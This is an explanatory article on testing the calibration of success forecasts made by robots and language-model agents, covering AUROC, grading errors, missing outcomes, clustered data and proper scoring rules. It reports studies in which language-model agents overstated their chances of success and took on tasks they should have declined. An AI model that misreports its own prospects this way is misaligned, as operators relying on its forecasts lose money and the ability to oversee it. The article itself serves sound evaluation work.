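# Testing whether an autonomous system's predicted chances of success match what happens

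## What it means for a predicted success probability to be calibrated

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, drones, and software agents that use a language model (a program trained to produce text) to edit files or issue commands. Many of these systems can forecast how a task will end, sometimes before they start it. The forecast may be a single probability of success, or it may give a probability for each of several outcomes, such as arriving within ten minutes, arriving later, and never arriving. The forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, tasks given an 80% chance of success should succeed 80% of the time.

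Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. It gives 100 of them a 90% chance of success, and 70 succeed. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance, and 40 succeed. Its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high at both levels, so the agent is miscalibrated, specifically overconfident. The forecasts still carry some information, since the tasks it rated at 90% succeeded more often than those it rated at 60%.

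### The definition

The probabilities that a forecast gives to every way a task could end make up its outcome distribution. When only success and failure count, one number p describes the whole distribution, with 1 − p left over for failure. Write Y = 1 for a success and Y = 0 for a failure. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, start from the old standard for rain forecasts (it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance) and put it as a condition on every value p that the forecaster uses:

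E[Y | forecast = p] = p

The left side is the average of Y over the tasks that received the forecast p. Because Y is either 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of those tasks that succeed. In the 200 tasks, the left side is 0.70 where the forecast was 0.90, and 0.40 where it was 0.60.

The same condition extends to forecasts with many possible outcomes. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes its strongest form, auto-calibration: whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have exactly that distribution. Checking this is feasible when the only outcomes are success and failure. With many possible outcomes it is hard, because the same forecast distribution seldom comes up twice, so testers use weaker conditions instead.

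Forecasts can meet a weaker condition than calibration, that their average equals the base rate, and still be badly calibrated. The base rate is the fraction of all tasks in the sample that succeed, which here is 110 out of 200, or 55%. Suppose a forecaster states 40% for the 100 tasks of which 70 succeeded and 70% for the 100 tasks of which 40 succeeded. The average forecast is 55%, equal to the base rate, but the forecasts are 30 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second.

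Calibration is defined over groups of tasks, so one failure after a 90% forecast doesn't show that the forecasts are miscalibrated. If they are calibrated, one in ten tasks with that forecast should fail. The definition groups tasks only by their forecast, so calibrated forecasts can still be wrong for particular kinds of task. Suppose 100 deliveries all carry a 70% forecast, and 48 of the 50 short trips succeed but only 22 of the 50 long trips do. The forecasts are calibrated because 70 of the 100 deliveries succeed, but a long trip has only a 44% chance of success. Stricter definitions also require forecasts to match success rates within such subgroups.

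### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, regardless of how high or low the forecasts are. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat it as a separate domain from calibration and note that a model can do well on either one and badly on the other. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random success had a higher forecast than a random failure. Ties count as half, a convention that *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays, states explicitly. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

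The 200 tasks contain 110 successes and 90 failures, which make 9,900 pairs of one success and one failure. In 70 × 60 = 4,200 pairs, the success had the 90% forecast and the failure had the 60% forecast. In another 70 × 30 + 40 × 60 = 4,500 pairs, both tasks had the same forecast. Each of these ties counts as half a pair, which adds 2,250. The AUROC is therefore 6,450 / 9,900, or about 0.65.

If every 90% forecast were changed to 70% and every 60% forecast to 40%, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on this record. The AUROC would stay at 0.65, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even women at extreme risk would appear not to need advanced surgery. A high AUROC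 is therefore no evidence that anyone can take the probabilities at face value. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models fail, includes the same warning about AUROC.

The opposite failure is a forecaster who states 55% on all 200 tasks. Of the tasks given 55%, exactly 55% succeed, so the forecasts are calibrated. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and an operator who must keep half of the robots at home learns nothing about which half. Something close to this turns up in real data. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares forecasts of Italian football matches and includes one that always gives the base rate. It was nearly perfectly calibrated and had almost no power to tell one match from another. (Even that much calibration depends on the future resembling the past. On a harder batch of tasks a constant 55% would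 simply be wrong.)

### Where the forecasts come from

Robots mostly get their forecasts from simulation. A world model predicts the next state of the robot and its surroundings from the current state and the robot's action. In each simulated run, called a rollout, the software starts from what the robot observes now, picks an action using the robot's own decision rule, draws the next state from the model, and repeats until the task ends. If 850 of 1,000 rollouts reach the target in time, the forecast is 85%. The rollouts also give a distribution of arrival times.

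Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, learn the world model from recorded trajectories and aim to produce reports such as 80% confidence in reaching a location within 10 minutes. A designer can also write the model by hand. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use a copy of the robot's simulated environment containing only the obstacles the robot already knew about. Their software reruns the simulation mid-task when an observation is very improbable under the model's earlier predictions, and the robot may then switch to another destination. With either kind of model, more rollouts reduce only sampling noise and do not correct omissions from the model, such as a missing crater.

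Planning software offers a second source, because a planner already has a model of the task and a measure of how well it went. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses both in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that scores a system's fitness for a task on five factors: the match between the user's intent and the task as programmed, the accuracy of the model, the quality of the planning algorithm, the predicted outcomes (called outcome assessment), and the record on similar tasks.

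Their running example is a truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step on the road. Simulating its plan many times gives a distribution of total points. An evaluator then sets a required standard z\*, for instance zero points, which with these rewards means arriving uncaught within ten steps. Let U be the average amount by which the simulated runs exceed z\*, with runs below it counting as zero, and let D be the average shortfall, with runs above it counting as zero. In its simplest form the outcome assessment is

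score = (U − D) / (U + D)

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run meets it. In one set of 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was below zero.

This score is not a probability, so it can't be checked directly against a success frequency. If a task is equally likely to end at −5 or at +25, and z\* is zero, then U is 12.5, D is 2.5 and the score is about 0.67, although the chance of meeting the standard is 50%. The large gain raises the score. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version for tasks that either succeed or fail, which ignores the margins and uses only the probability on each side of the standard. In that version, U is p and D is 1 − p, so the score equals 2p − 1, and a score of 0.8 converts to a 90% forecast that a tester can check.

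A language model can state its chance of success as a number. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had agents write their next action at every step, followed by a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The target is P(Y = 1 | history), the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far, not the probability that the latest step was correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, running on the same model, make the forecast after seeing the task alone, a partial attempt or the finished work. PredictaBoard pairs a language model with an assessor, a second model used only to predict the first one's success.

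A forecast from rollouts is the fraction of simulated runs that succeed. A probability that a language model writes is not based on such a count, and so far these probabilities have mostly been too high. The definition of calibration is the same for both because it uses only the forecast and the outcome.

### What the number decides

An operator can use the forecast before, during and after a task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a study in which 255 people each decided 40 times whether to dispatch the doughnut truck. Giving them reports on predicted outcomes, planner quality or both raised their scores strongly and hardly changed how long they took. For coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues describe using forecasts to stop an attempt early if it is likely to fail, and to send doubtful finished work to a human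 reviewer while accepting the rest automatically.

All these decisions compare the forecast with a threshold, and the threshold follows from costs. Let a success earn G and a failure cost L, and let declining the task earn nothing. Attempting it earns pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let language models accept or decline contracts for programming tasks. Each contract paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, so it was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models took on work they should have declined.

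Applying the same contracts to the 200 tasks shows when miscalibration costs money. In the examples below, each success earns $1 and the cost of a failure varies.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Profit expected from the stated 90% and 60% | Profit obtained | Profit with forecasts of 70% and 40% | Profit with 55% on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $100 | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| $2 | 67% | $70 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
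| $3 | 75% | $60 | −$20 | $0 | $0 |

At a failure cost of $1, the agent accepts every task, including those it forecasts at 60%, which lose $20 in total. At $2, it accepts only the tasks it forecasts at 90%, as it would with calibrated forecasts. At $3, the error loses money again because the agent still accepts those tasks, even though their true success rate of 70% is below the 75% threshold. A 20-point gap between the forecast and the true rate therefore matters only when a threshold falls inside it, and the forecaster's builder often does not know what thresholds its users will have.

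The expected profit is wrong in every row, even where the choice is right. Derr and colleagues say one of the two main reasons to want calibrated forecasts is that they let a decision maker estimate future losses. The constant forecast of 55% does this well. At a failure cost of $1, the expected and actual profits are both $20. But that profit is half of what the forecasts of 70% and 40% would earn, because the constant forecast doesn't identify the better half of the tasks.

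Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. For the ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors often recommend advanced surgery from a 10% risk upwards. This amounts to accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, or valuing the benefit of a necessary operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. With G = 9 and L = 1, the formula gives the same 10%. If the agent can instead hand the task to a person who would certainly succeed but costs H, it should carry on alone only when p exceeds 1 − H / (G + L). With G at $1, L at $3 and H at 50 cents, the threshold is 87.5%. An agent that states 90% but succeeds 70% of the time would keep the task and lose 20 cents on average, whereas handing it over would earn 50 cents.

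### Randomness and ignorance

A forecast of 50% can mean that the outcome is a toss-up or that the forecaster does not know enough to say more. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the forecaster has no idea which. The only sensible forecast is 50%. The variance of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which here is 0.25. Telling the forecaster which kind of coin it is would reduce the variance to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This 0.16 is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true outcome probabilities, given a fixed set of information, are known. The other 0.09 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing those probabilities and would be removed by a long run of practice tosses.

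The sum is an instance of the law of total variance, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use to define the two parts. With θ for the unknown true probability and p for its average,

p(1 − p) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. An ordinary fair coin also gets a forecast of 50%, but all of its 0.25 is aleatoric. The stated number is the same for both coins.

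The phrase "given a fixed set of information" matters in this definition because the figure of 0.16 holds only for someone who knows the coin's bias and nothing else. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a forecaster who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict its landing better than chance, so what had counted as randomness would become missing knowledge. Haußmann and colleagues say the same about dice, and give radioactive decay as a case where, on the standard theory, no further information would help. A delivery robot's tasks are much more like the coin than like radioactive decay. A forecaster that has only the map and the address must treat a traffic jam as chance, but it could look the jam up if it had a live traffic feed.

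Much of the machine-learning literature is careless on this point. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty to mean several different mathematical quantities each. They recommend starting instead from the decision at hand and its loss, which determines the measure of uncertainty. Squared error on a point prediction gives the variance, as in the coin calculation, and a logarithmic penalty on a stated distribution gives Shannon entropy.

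## Choosing the event to forecast and collecting forecasts with outcomes

Each of the 200 tasks in the earlier examples had one forecast and one undisputed outcome. Testers of a real system have to build such a record themselves. A mistake at this stage can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated or hide a real fault, and better statistical analysis afterwards won't fix it.

### Defining the event

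"The robot will deliver the parcel" is too vague to score, because it is unclear whether a parcel left with a neighbour or delivered an hour late counts. A usable version is "The robot, running software version 4.2, will leave the parcel undamaged at the right door within 30 minutes of dispatch, without anyone taking over the controls." The tester also states which tasks the forecast covers, for instance a random sample of next month's orders in one district. The tester writes all of this down before the first run, because a tester who has seen the outcomes can easily settle doubtful cases in the forecaster's favour.

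The choice of success criterion matters a great deal for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) resolves the issue. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate. That gap is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that the projects had merged. An agent's calibrated forecasts of passing the tests would therefore be badly overconfident as forecasts of a merge.

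Limits on time and cost are also part of the event. Barkan and colleagues gave each agent 70 tool calls (commands or file operations) per issue and asked for the chance that it would succeed within that limit. A looser limit can make an agent more likely to produce an answer without improving the answers. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents operate specialist scientific software under limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With the small and medium language models, more runs produced an answer when given more time, but the answers were worse on average.

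The same experiment shows why the tester must fix the system's configuration. Some agents had to predict their own score and, on average, predicted too high. The error shrank sharply when the prompt contained a full recipe for the task, and the smallest of the three main models was the most overconfident. A calibration result therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and limits tested. It also applies only to the sampling temperature used, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, and gives an invented example in which doing so raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

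### When the forecaster answers

A forecast depends on what the forecaster has seen, so forecasts made before, during and after a task estimate different probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish the three for coding agents, and Israelsen and colleagues do the same for robots.

Suppose a robot forecasts a 60% chance of success for each of 100 trips before setting off. Halfway through, it raises the forecast to 90% for the 50 trips that are ahead of schedule and lowers it to 30% for the 50 that are behind. If 45 trips in the first group and 15 in the second succeed, the early and midway forecasts are both perfectly calibrated, although they differ on every trip. An operator can use the early forecasts to decide whether to send the robot and the midway forecasts to decide whether to call it back.

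Testing early and midway forecasts together can hide errors. If 60 of 100 trips succeed after an early forecast of 70%, and 80 of 100 after a midway forecast of 70%, the pooled record of 140 successes in 200 matches the forecast exactly, even though each set is off by ten percentage points. The tester should therefore test the forecasts from each stage separately, and choose stages that a live system can recognise. Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run's total steps, which works on finished recordings, but nobody knows the total during a run. A monitor in use would need a fixed step number or a fixed time.

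The forecast must also come before the event it forecasts. On short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task there before giving its forecast. Kaddour and colleagues barred their pre-execution forecasters from running code and gave every forecaster read-only access, so that none could look at test results. Logging each forecast with its time, task, run, step and system version lets others check the order afterwards.

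Some forecasts will be missing, and how the tester handles them can change the result. Hathidara replaced missing or garbled forecasts with 50%. On recorded runs of an untrained agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the AUROC was 0.61 on the steps where the agent had written a usable number and 0.52 when the replaced forecasts were included. The first figure measures the forecasts the model produces and the second measures the whole forecasting system, so a tester should publish both, along with the share of forecasts that were missing.

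### Errors in grading

A grader can pass a run that failed (a false pass) or fail a run that succeeded (a false fail). Among the tasks that received one particular forecast, let t be the true success rate. Let a be the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and b the share of successful runs that it fails. Then

recorded rate = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

With a true rate of 90% and both errors at 5%, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, so perfectly calibrated forecasts of 90% would look four points too high. At a true rate of 10% the recorded rate is 14%, and at 50% the two errors cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the recorded rate is too high when the true rate t is below a / (a + b) and too low when t is above it, where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. With 30% false passes and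 10% false fails, the crossover is at 75%.

Code graders often have error rates above 5%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the patches that had passed the original tests. Some of those rejections may be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details of the reference solution, and that the count of rejected patches still depends on the revised tests. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a study of tests that coding agents write for themselves, the configuration that caught the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. A grader with those error rates would record a true success rate of 90% as 46%.

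Grading errors can distort published calibration results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some have tests that reject valid solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks from this benchmark. One of their models gave finished patches an average 73% chance of being correct, while the recorded success rate was 35%. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and a correct patch had been marked as a failure on every one, the true rate would be 65%, so grading errors could account for much of the gap but not all of it.

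If the tester knows a and b, the formula can run backwards, a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

t = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 gives back 0.90. People estimate a and b by regrading a sample of the runs, which has to be fairly large. In one case that Lee and colleagues work out, with 30% false passes, 10% false fails and a recorded rate of 30%, people need to regrade about 200 runs to get a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many runs the machine has graded.

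The denominator shrinks as the grader gets worse, which magnifies every error in the estimates, and at the extreme no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of a customer-transaction agent in live use and caught only about 20% of the faults. In one batch it flagged nothing, but a reported fault rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate.

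Applying one pair of error rates to all runs is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this can bias a comparison between two models if the grader's error rates differ between them. Error rates could also differ across forecast levels, because plausible-looking work may fool both the forecaster and the grader, producing more false passes among high forecasts. The regraded sample should therefore include runs from every forecast level. Another sign of grading error is a recorded success rate that stays well away from 0% and 100% even for the most extreme forecasts.

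### Outcomes that are missing or altered

When an agent declines a task, there is no outcome to record. If it declines every task forecast below 50%, the record can't be used to test calibration in that range, but the test remains valid for forecasts of 50% or higher because calibration is defined separately for each forecast value. Choosing tasks based on something other than the forecast can bias the test. Suppose 100 deliveries all have a 70% forecast, and the true chance of success is 90% on the 50 dry days and 50% on the 50 wet ones. If the operator sends the robot out only in dry weather, 90% of the recorded trips succeed and the forecasts look 20 points too low.

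Testers can check whether the accepted tasks are unrepresentative by comparing them with declined tasks that had the same forecast, for instance by weather, distance or customer. They can correct the problem by having the system attempt a random share of the declined tasks, in a simulator if real failures would be dangerous. In their experiment with paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues had established beforehand whether the model could do each task, so they could also score its forecasts on the contracts it declined.

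Runs that hit the time limit can drop out of the record in a similar way. Wiedmann and colleagues did not score runs that ended without an answer, and the share of runs that finished ranged from 62% to 95% across tasks. On the 62% task, predicting how RNA molecules fold, about 91% of the finished runs beat a trivial answer by a set margin. If that counts as success, a forecast of 90% looks right for finished runs, but the success rate falls to 56% when unfinished runs count as failures.

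Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted every timeout as a wrong answer, reasoning that this reflects real use. That rule is right whenever the deadline is part of the event being forecast. But the tester can allow a rerun after a power cut in the test laboratory, provided the rule allowing it is set before the run and applies whether or not the run was going well.

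Human help changes the outcome. Suppose a robot correctly forecasts a 40% chance of success for each of 100 trips. A remote operator takes over 50 of them at random and completes them all, while 20 of the other 50 succeed. The log contains 70 successes, so the robot looks far too pessimistic. If the takeovers are counted as failures, there are only 20 successes, and the robot looks too optimistic. Neither figure measures how often the robot would have succeeded alone. The 50 trips without help do measure this, but only because the operator chose at random. Real operators step in when a run is going badly or when the forecast is low, and the latter is the use Hathidara has in mind for an agent's confidence.

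The log should therefore record every takeover, with its time and reason. The tester can then forecast success without a takeover instead. This event is easy to score, but its probability changes whenever operators become more or less willing to take over. Alternatively, the tester can let a random share of doubtful runs continue without a takeover, where that is safe. The system may also change its own goal. If a robot gives up on one destination and reaches another, the run does not count as a success for a forecast about the first.

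### Leaked answers and easy tasks

If the agent can find the answer to a test task, it will succeed more often in the test than in use. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches that one agent wrote for SWE-bench issues. In about a third of those cases, the issue text contained the complete solution. A tester can look for such leaks by reading the task texts and comparing success rates on old public tasks with those on newly written tasks of similar difficulty.

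A leak to the forecaster has a different effect, because it makes the forecasts more accurate without making the forecaster better at predicting outcomes it can't see. In a similar case, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution, and the agents' predictions of their own scores became much more accurate. They provided the tool deliberately, but a forecaster that found the test results by accident would gain the same advantage, then lose its calibration in use, when those results weren't available.

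Test tasks may also be easier than the real work. In the sample of SWE-bench Verified issues that the maintainers reviewed, the human-written fix changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier comparison by the same research group, the average was over 500. A system that is calibrated on small fixes may not be calibrated on large ones. Before trusting a result, the tester should compare the test tasks with a sample of real ones on the factors that affect difficulty, such as length, distance, weather or the number of files. If the mix of difficulty differs, separate results for easy and hard tasks are more useful than one overall figure.

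### How much the data are worth

Most statistical tests assume that the pairs of forecast and outcome are independent. Pairs from the same run are not independent, because they share a single outcome. For example, 30 forecasts during one failed delivery provide only one failure. Separate runs of the same task share its difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Let r be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. If there are n tasks with k runs each, and one outcome has variance v, the variance of the average is

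v × [r/n + (1 − r)/(nk)] = v/(nk) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The first factor on the right is the variance that nk independent runs would give. The second is the design effect, the factor by which repeating tasks increases that variance. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses it to convert repeated runs into an equivalent number of independent ones. For 100 tasks run 5 times each with r = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 500 runs give the same precision as 500 / 3.4, or about 147, independent runs. If 70% of the runs succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 7.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0 when all 500 runs are treated as independent.

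An r of 0.6 is realistic, since Mustahsan and colleagues measured values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. (Their recommended standard error treats every run as independent, which contradicts their own breakdown of the variance.) With r at 0.6, even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks provide no more information than about 167 independent runs (100 / 0.6), whereas 500 different tasks run once each provide as much as 500. New tasks are therefore a better use of the budget for checking overall calibration, while repeated runs are useful for isolating randomness within a task.

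In a calibration test, r should measure how strongly the difference between outcome and forecast is correlated across runs of the same task. If the forecaster knew each task's true chance of success, these differences would be unrelated from run to run and r would be zero. If it gave every task the same number, the differences would still contain all the variation in task difficulty, and r would be higher. The tester can't know beforehand which case applies and should estimate r from the runs.

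A simpler method needs no formula for r. The tester resamples by task, a procedure called a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the data, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, take all its runs and all their forecasts.
3. Compute the calibration measure on this new data set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

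Hathidara resampled by task for live agents but by step for recorded ones, and acknowledges that resampling by step understates the uncertainty. The maintainer study resampled single patches, although several models had attempted the same issues, so its intervals may also be too narrow. If tasks come in families, such as ten bugs in one program or ten trips to one building, the tester should resample whole families. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

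Whether to adjust standard errors for clustering depends on what the tester wants to claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the adjustment is needed when the groups in the data are a sample from a larger population of groups. A robot that will only serve the same 100 routes it was tested on doesn't need it for that reason, because there are no other routes to generalise to. For most systems, the test tasks represent a larger set of tasks, so the adjustment is needed.

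### Progress and difficulty that look like foresight

Pooling steps from different tasks causes a subtler problem than narrow intervals. In the invented record below, an agent attempts 50 easy and 50 hard tasks once each. It states its confidence at step 3, and again at step 15 if it is still working.

| Task | Step | Stated confidence | Runs that go on to succeed | Runs that go on to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
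| Easy | 3 | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Easy | 15 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Hard | 3 | 60% | 10 | 40 |
| Hard | 15 | 20% | 5 | 40 |

The 160 forecasts have a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but they reflect only how hard the task is and how long the run has lasted. The agent gives the same forecast to every run of the same kind at the same step, so within each such group the forecasts do not separate successes from failures, and the AUROC is 0.5. Differences in how long runs have lasted are enough to raise the pooled figure. On the easy tasks, pooling the two steps gives 0.69, because most successful runs have finished by step 15 and the failing ones are still going.

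Hathidara found the same effect in real data. For an untrained agent in ALFWorld, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 over all steps. A rule that used only the step number, ranking earlier steps above later ones, reached 0.82. Over the first three steps, the rule fell to 0.50 and the agent's confidence to 0.69. Hathidara then uses four versions of the AUROC to separate difficulty, progress and foresight about the particular attempt.

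Long failures also distort calibration. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs because the failed runs were much longer. A forecaster that gave a 20% chance of success at every step would be calibrated if each run counted once, but its forecasts would look about 14 percentage points too high if each step counted once. The tester can avoid this by using one forecast per run, taken at a fixed step that every run reaches.

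Whether task difficulty is a confound depends on the decision the forecasts will inform. When an operator is choosing which tasks to give the agent, the forecasts should reflect that easy tasks succeed more often. But an operator deciding whether to stop a run at step 15 already knows the task and the step, so they need forecasts that differ between runs of the same task at that step.

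## Scoring the forecasts with proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns each pair of forecast and outcome into a penalty, and the average penalty measures how accurate the forecasts were. Some rules reward a forecaster for misstating its probabilities. Testers therefore use proper scoring rules, whose expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the probability it believes. A rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scores as rewards, where higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better.

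### Three strictly proper rules

Let q be the stated probability of success. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compares three common rules:

| Rule | Penalty after a success | Penalty after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Spherical | −q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | −(1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) |

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, the logarithmic score from 0 to infinity, and the spherical score from −1 to 0. After a forecast of 90%, a success costs 0.01 on the Brier score and a failure costs 0.81. (Some older papers use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large.)

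To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, let p be the true chance of success, or the chance the forecaster believes in. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the (q − p)² part of the expected score, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The other part, p(1 − p), is the variance of the outcome and remains even when the forecast is perfect. It follows, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, that an error of ten percentage points in either direction adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true chance.

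Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) differentiate the expected logarithmic score in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. The slope of the expected penalty is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is again at q = p. The proof for the spherical score is geometric and uses two arrows from the origin, one to (q, 1 − q) and the other to (p, 1 − p). The expected penalty is minus the length of the arrow for p, times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is lowest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only at q = p.

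Absolute error, the plain distance between q and the outcome, looks like a natural alternative but is not proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected penalty is a straight line in q. If p is above 50%, the line slopes down and stating 100% gives the lowest expected penalty. If p is below 50%, stating 0% does. With a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.42, while rounding up to 100% lowers it to 0.30. In the 200-task example, the agent's forecasts of 90% and 60% have a mean absolute error of 0.43. Correcting them to the observed success rates of 70% and 40% would raise the error to 0.45, so fixing the overconfidence would worsen the score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) rejects the same rule when it is written as a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

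*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that a penalty based only on the size of the error must meet a symmetry condition to be proper. The squared error is the only power of the error that meets it. Cubed error also penalises large errors more heavily, but when the true chance is 80%, the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating 67%.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

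Strictly proper rules agree on the best forecast but can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance is 80%. The expected penalties are:

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | 0.526 | −0.814 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | −0.825 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.545 | −0.817 |

If the true chance of success is 80%, forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected Brier score. The cautious 70% forecast has a better expected logarithmic score, while the bolder 90% forecast has a better expected spherical score. Machete proves that this pattern holds in general for equal errors in opposite directions.

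The Brier and logarithmic scores differ more when forecast probabilities are close to zero or one. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the average over all tasks. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from solar-flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite logarithmic score, while a set from Trinity College Dublin had a finite one. Yet the Korean forecasts had the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.184 against 0.193).

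Autonomous systems can easily give a forecast of 100%. A language model that answers in whole numbers can state 100, and a system that forecasts from 1,000 simulated runs gives 100% if they all succeed. For simulated runs, the tester can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count and here gives 1,001 / 1,002, or 99.9%. For stated numbers, the tester can set a cap before the test, such as reading 100 as 99.5%, and should publish the cap because it affects the score.

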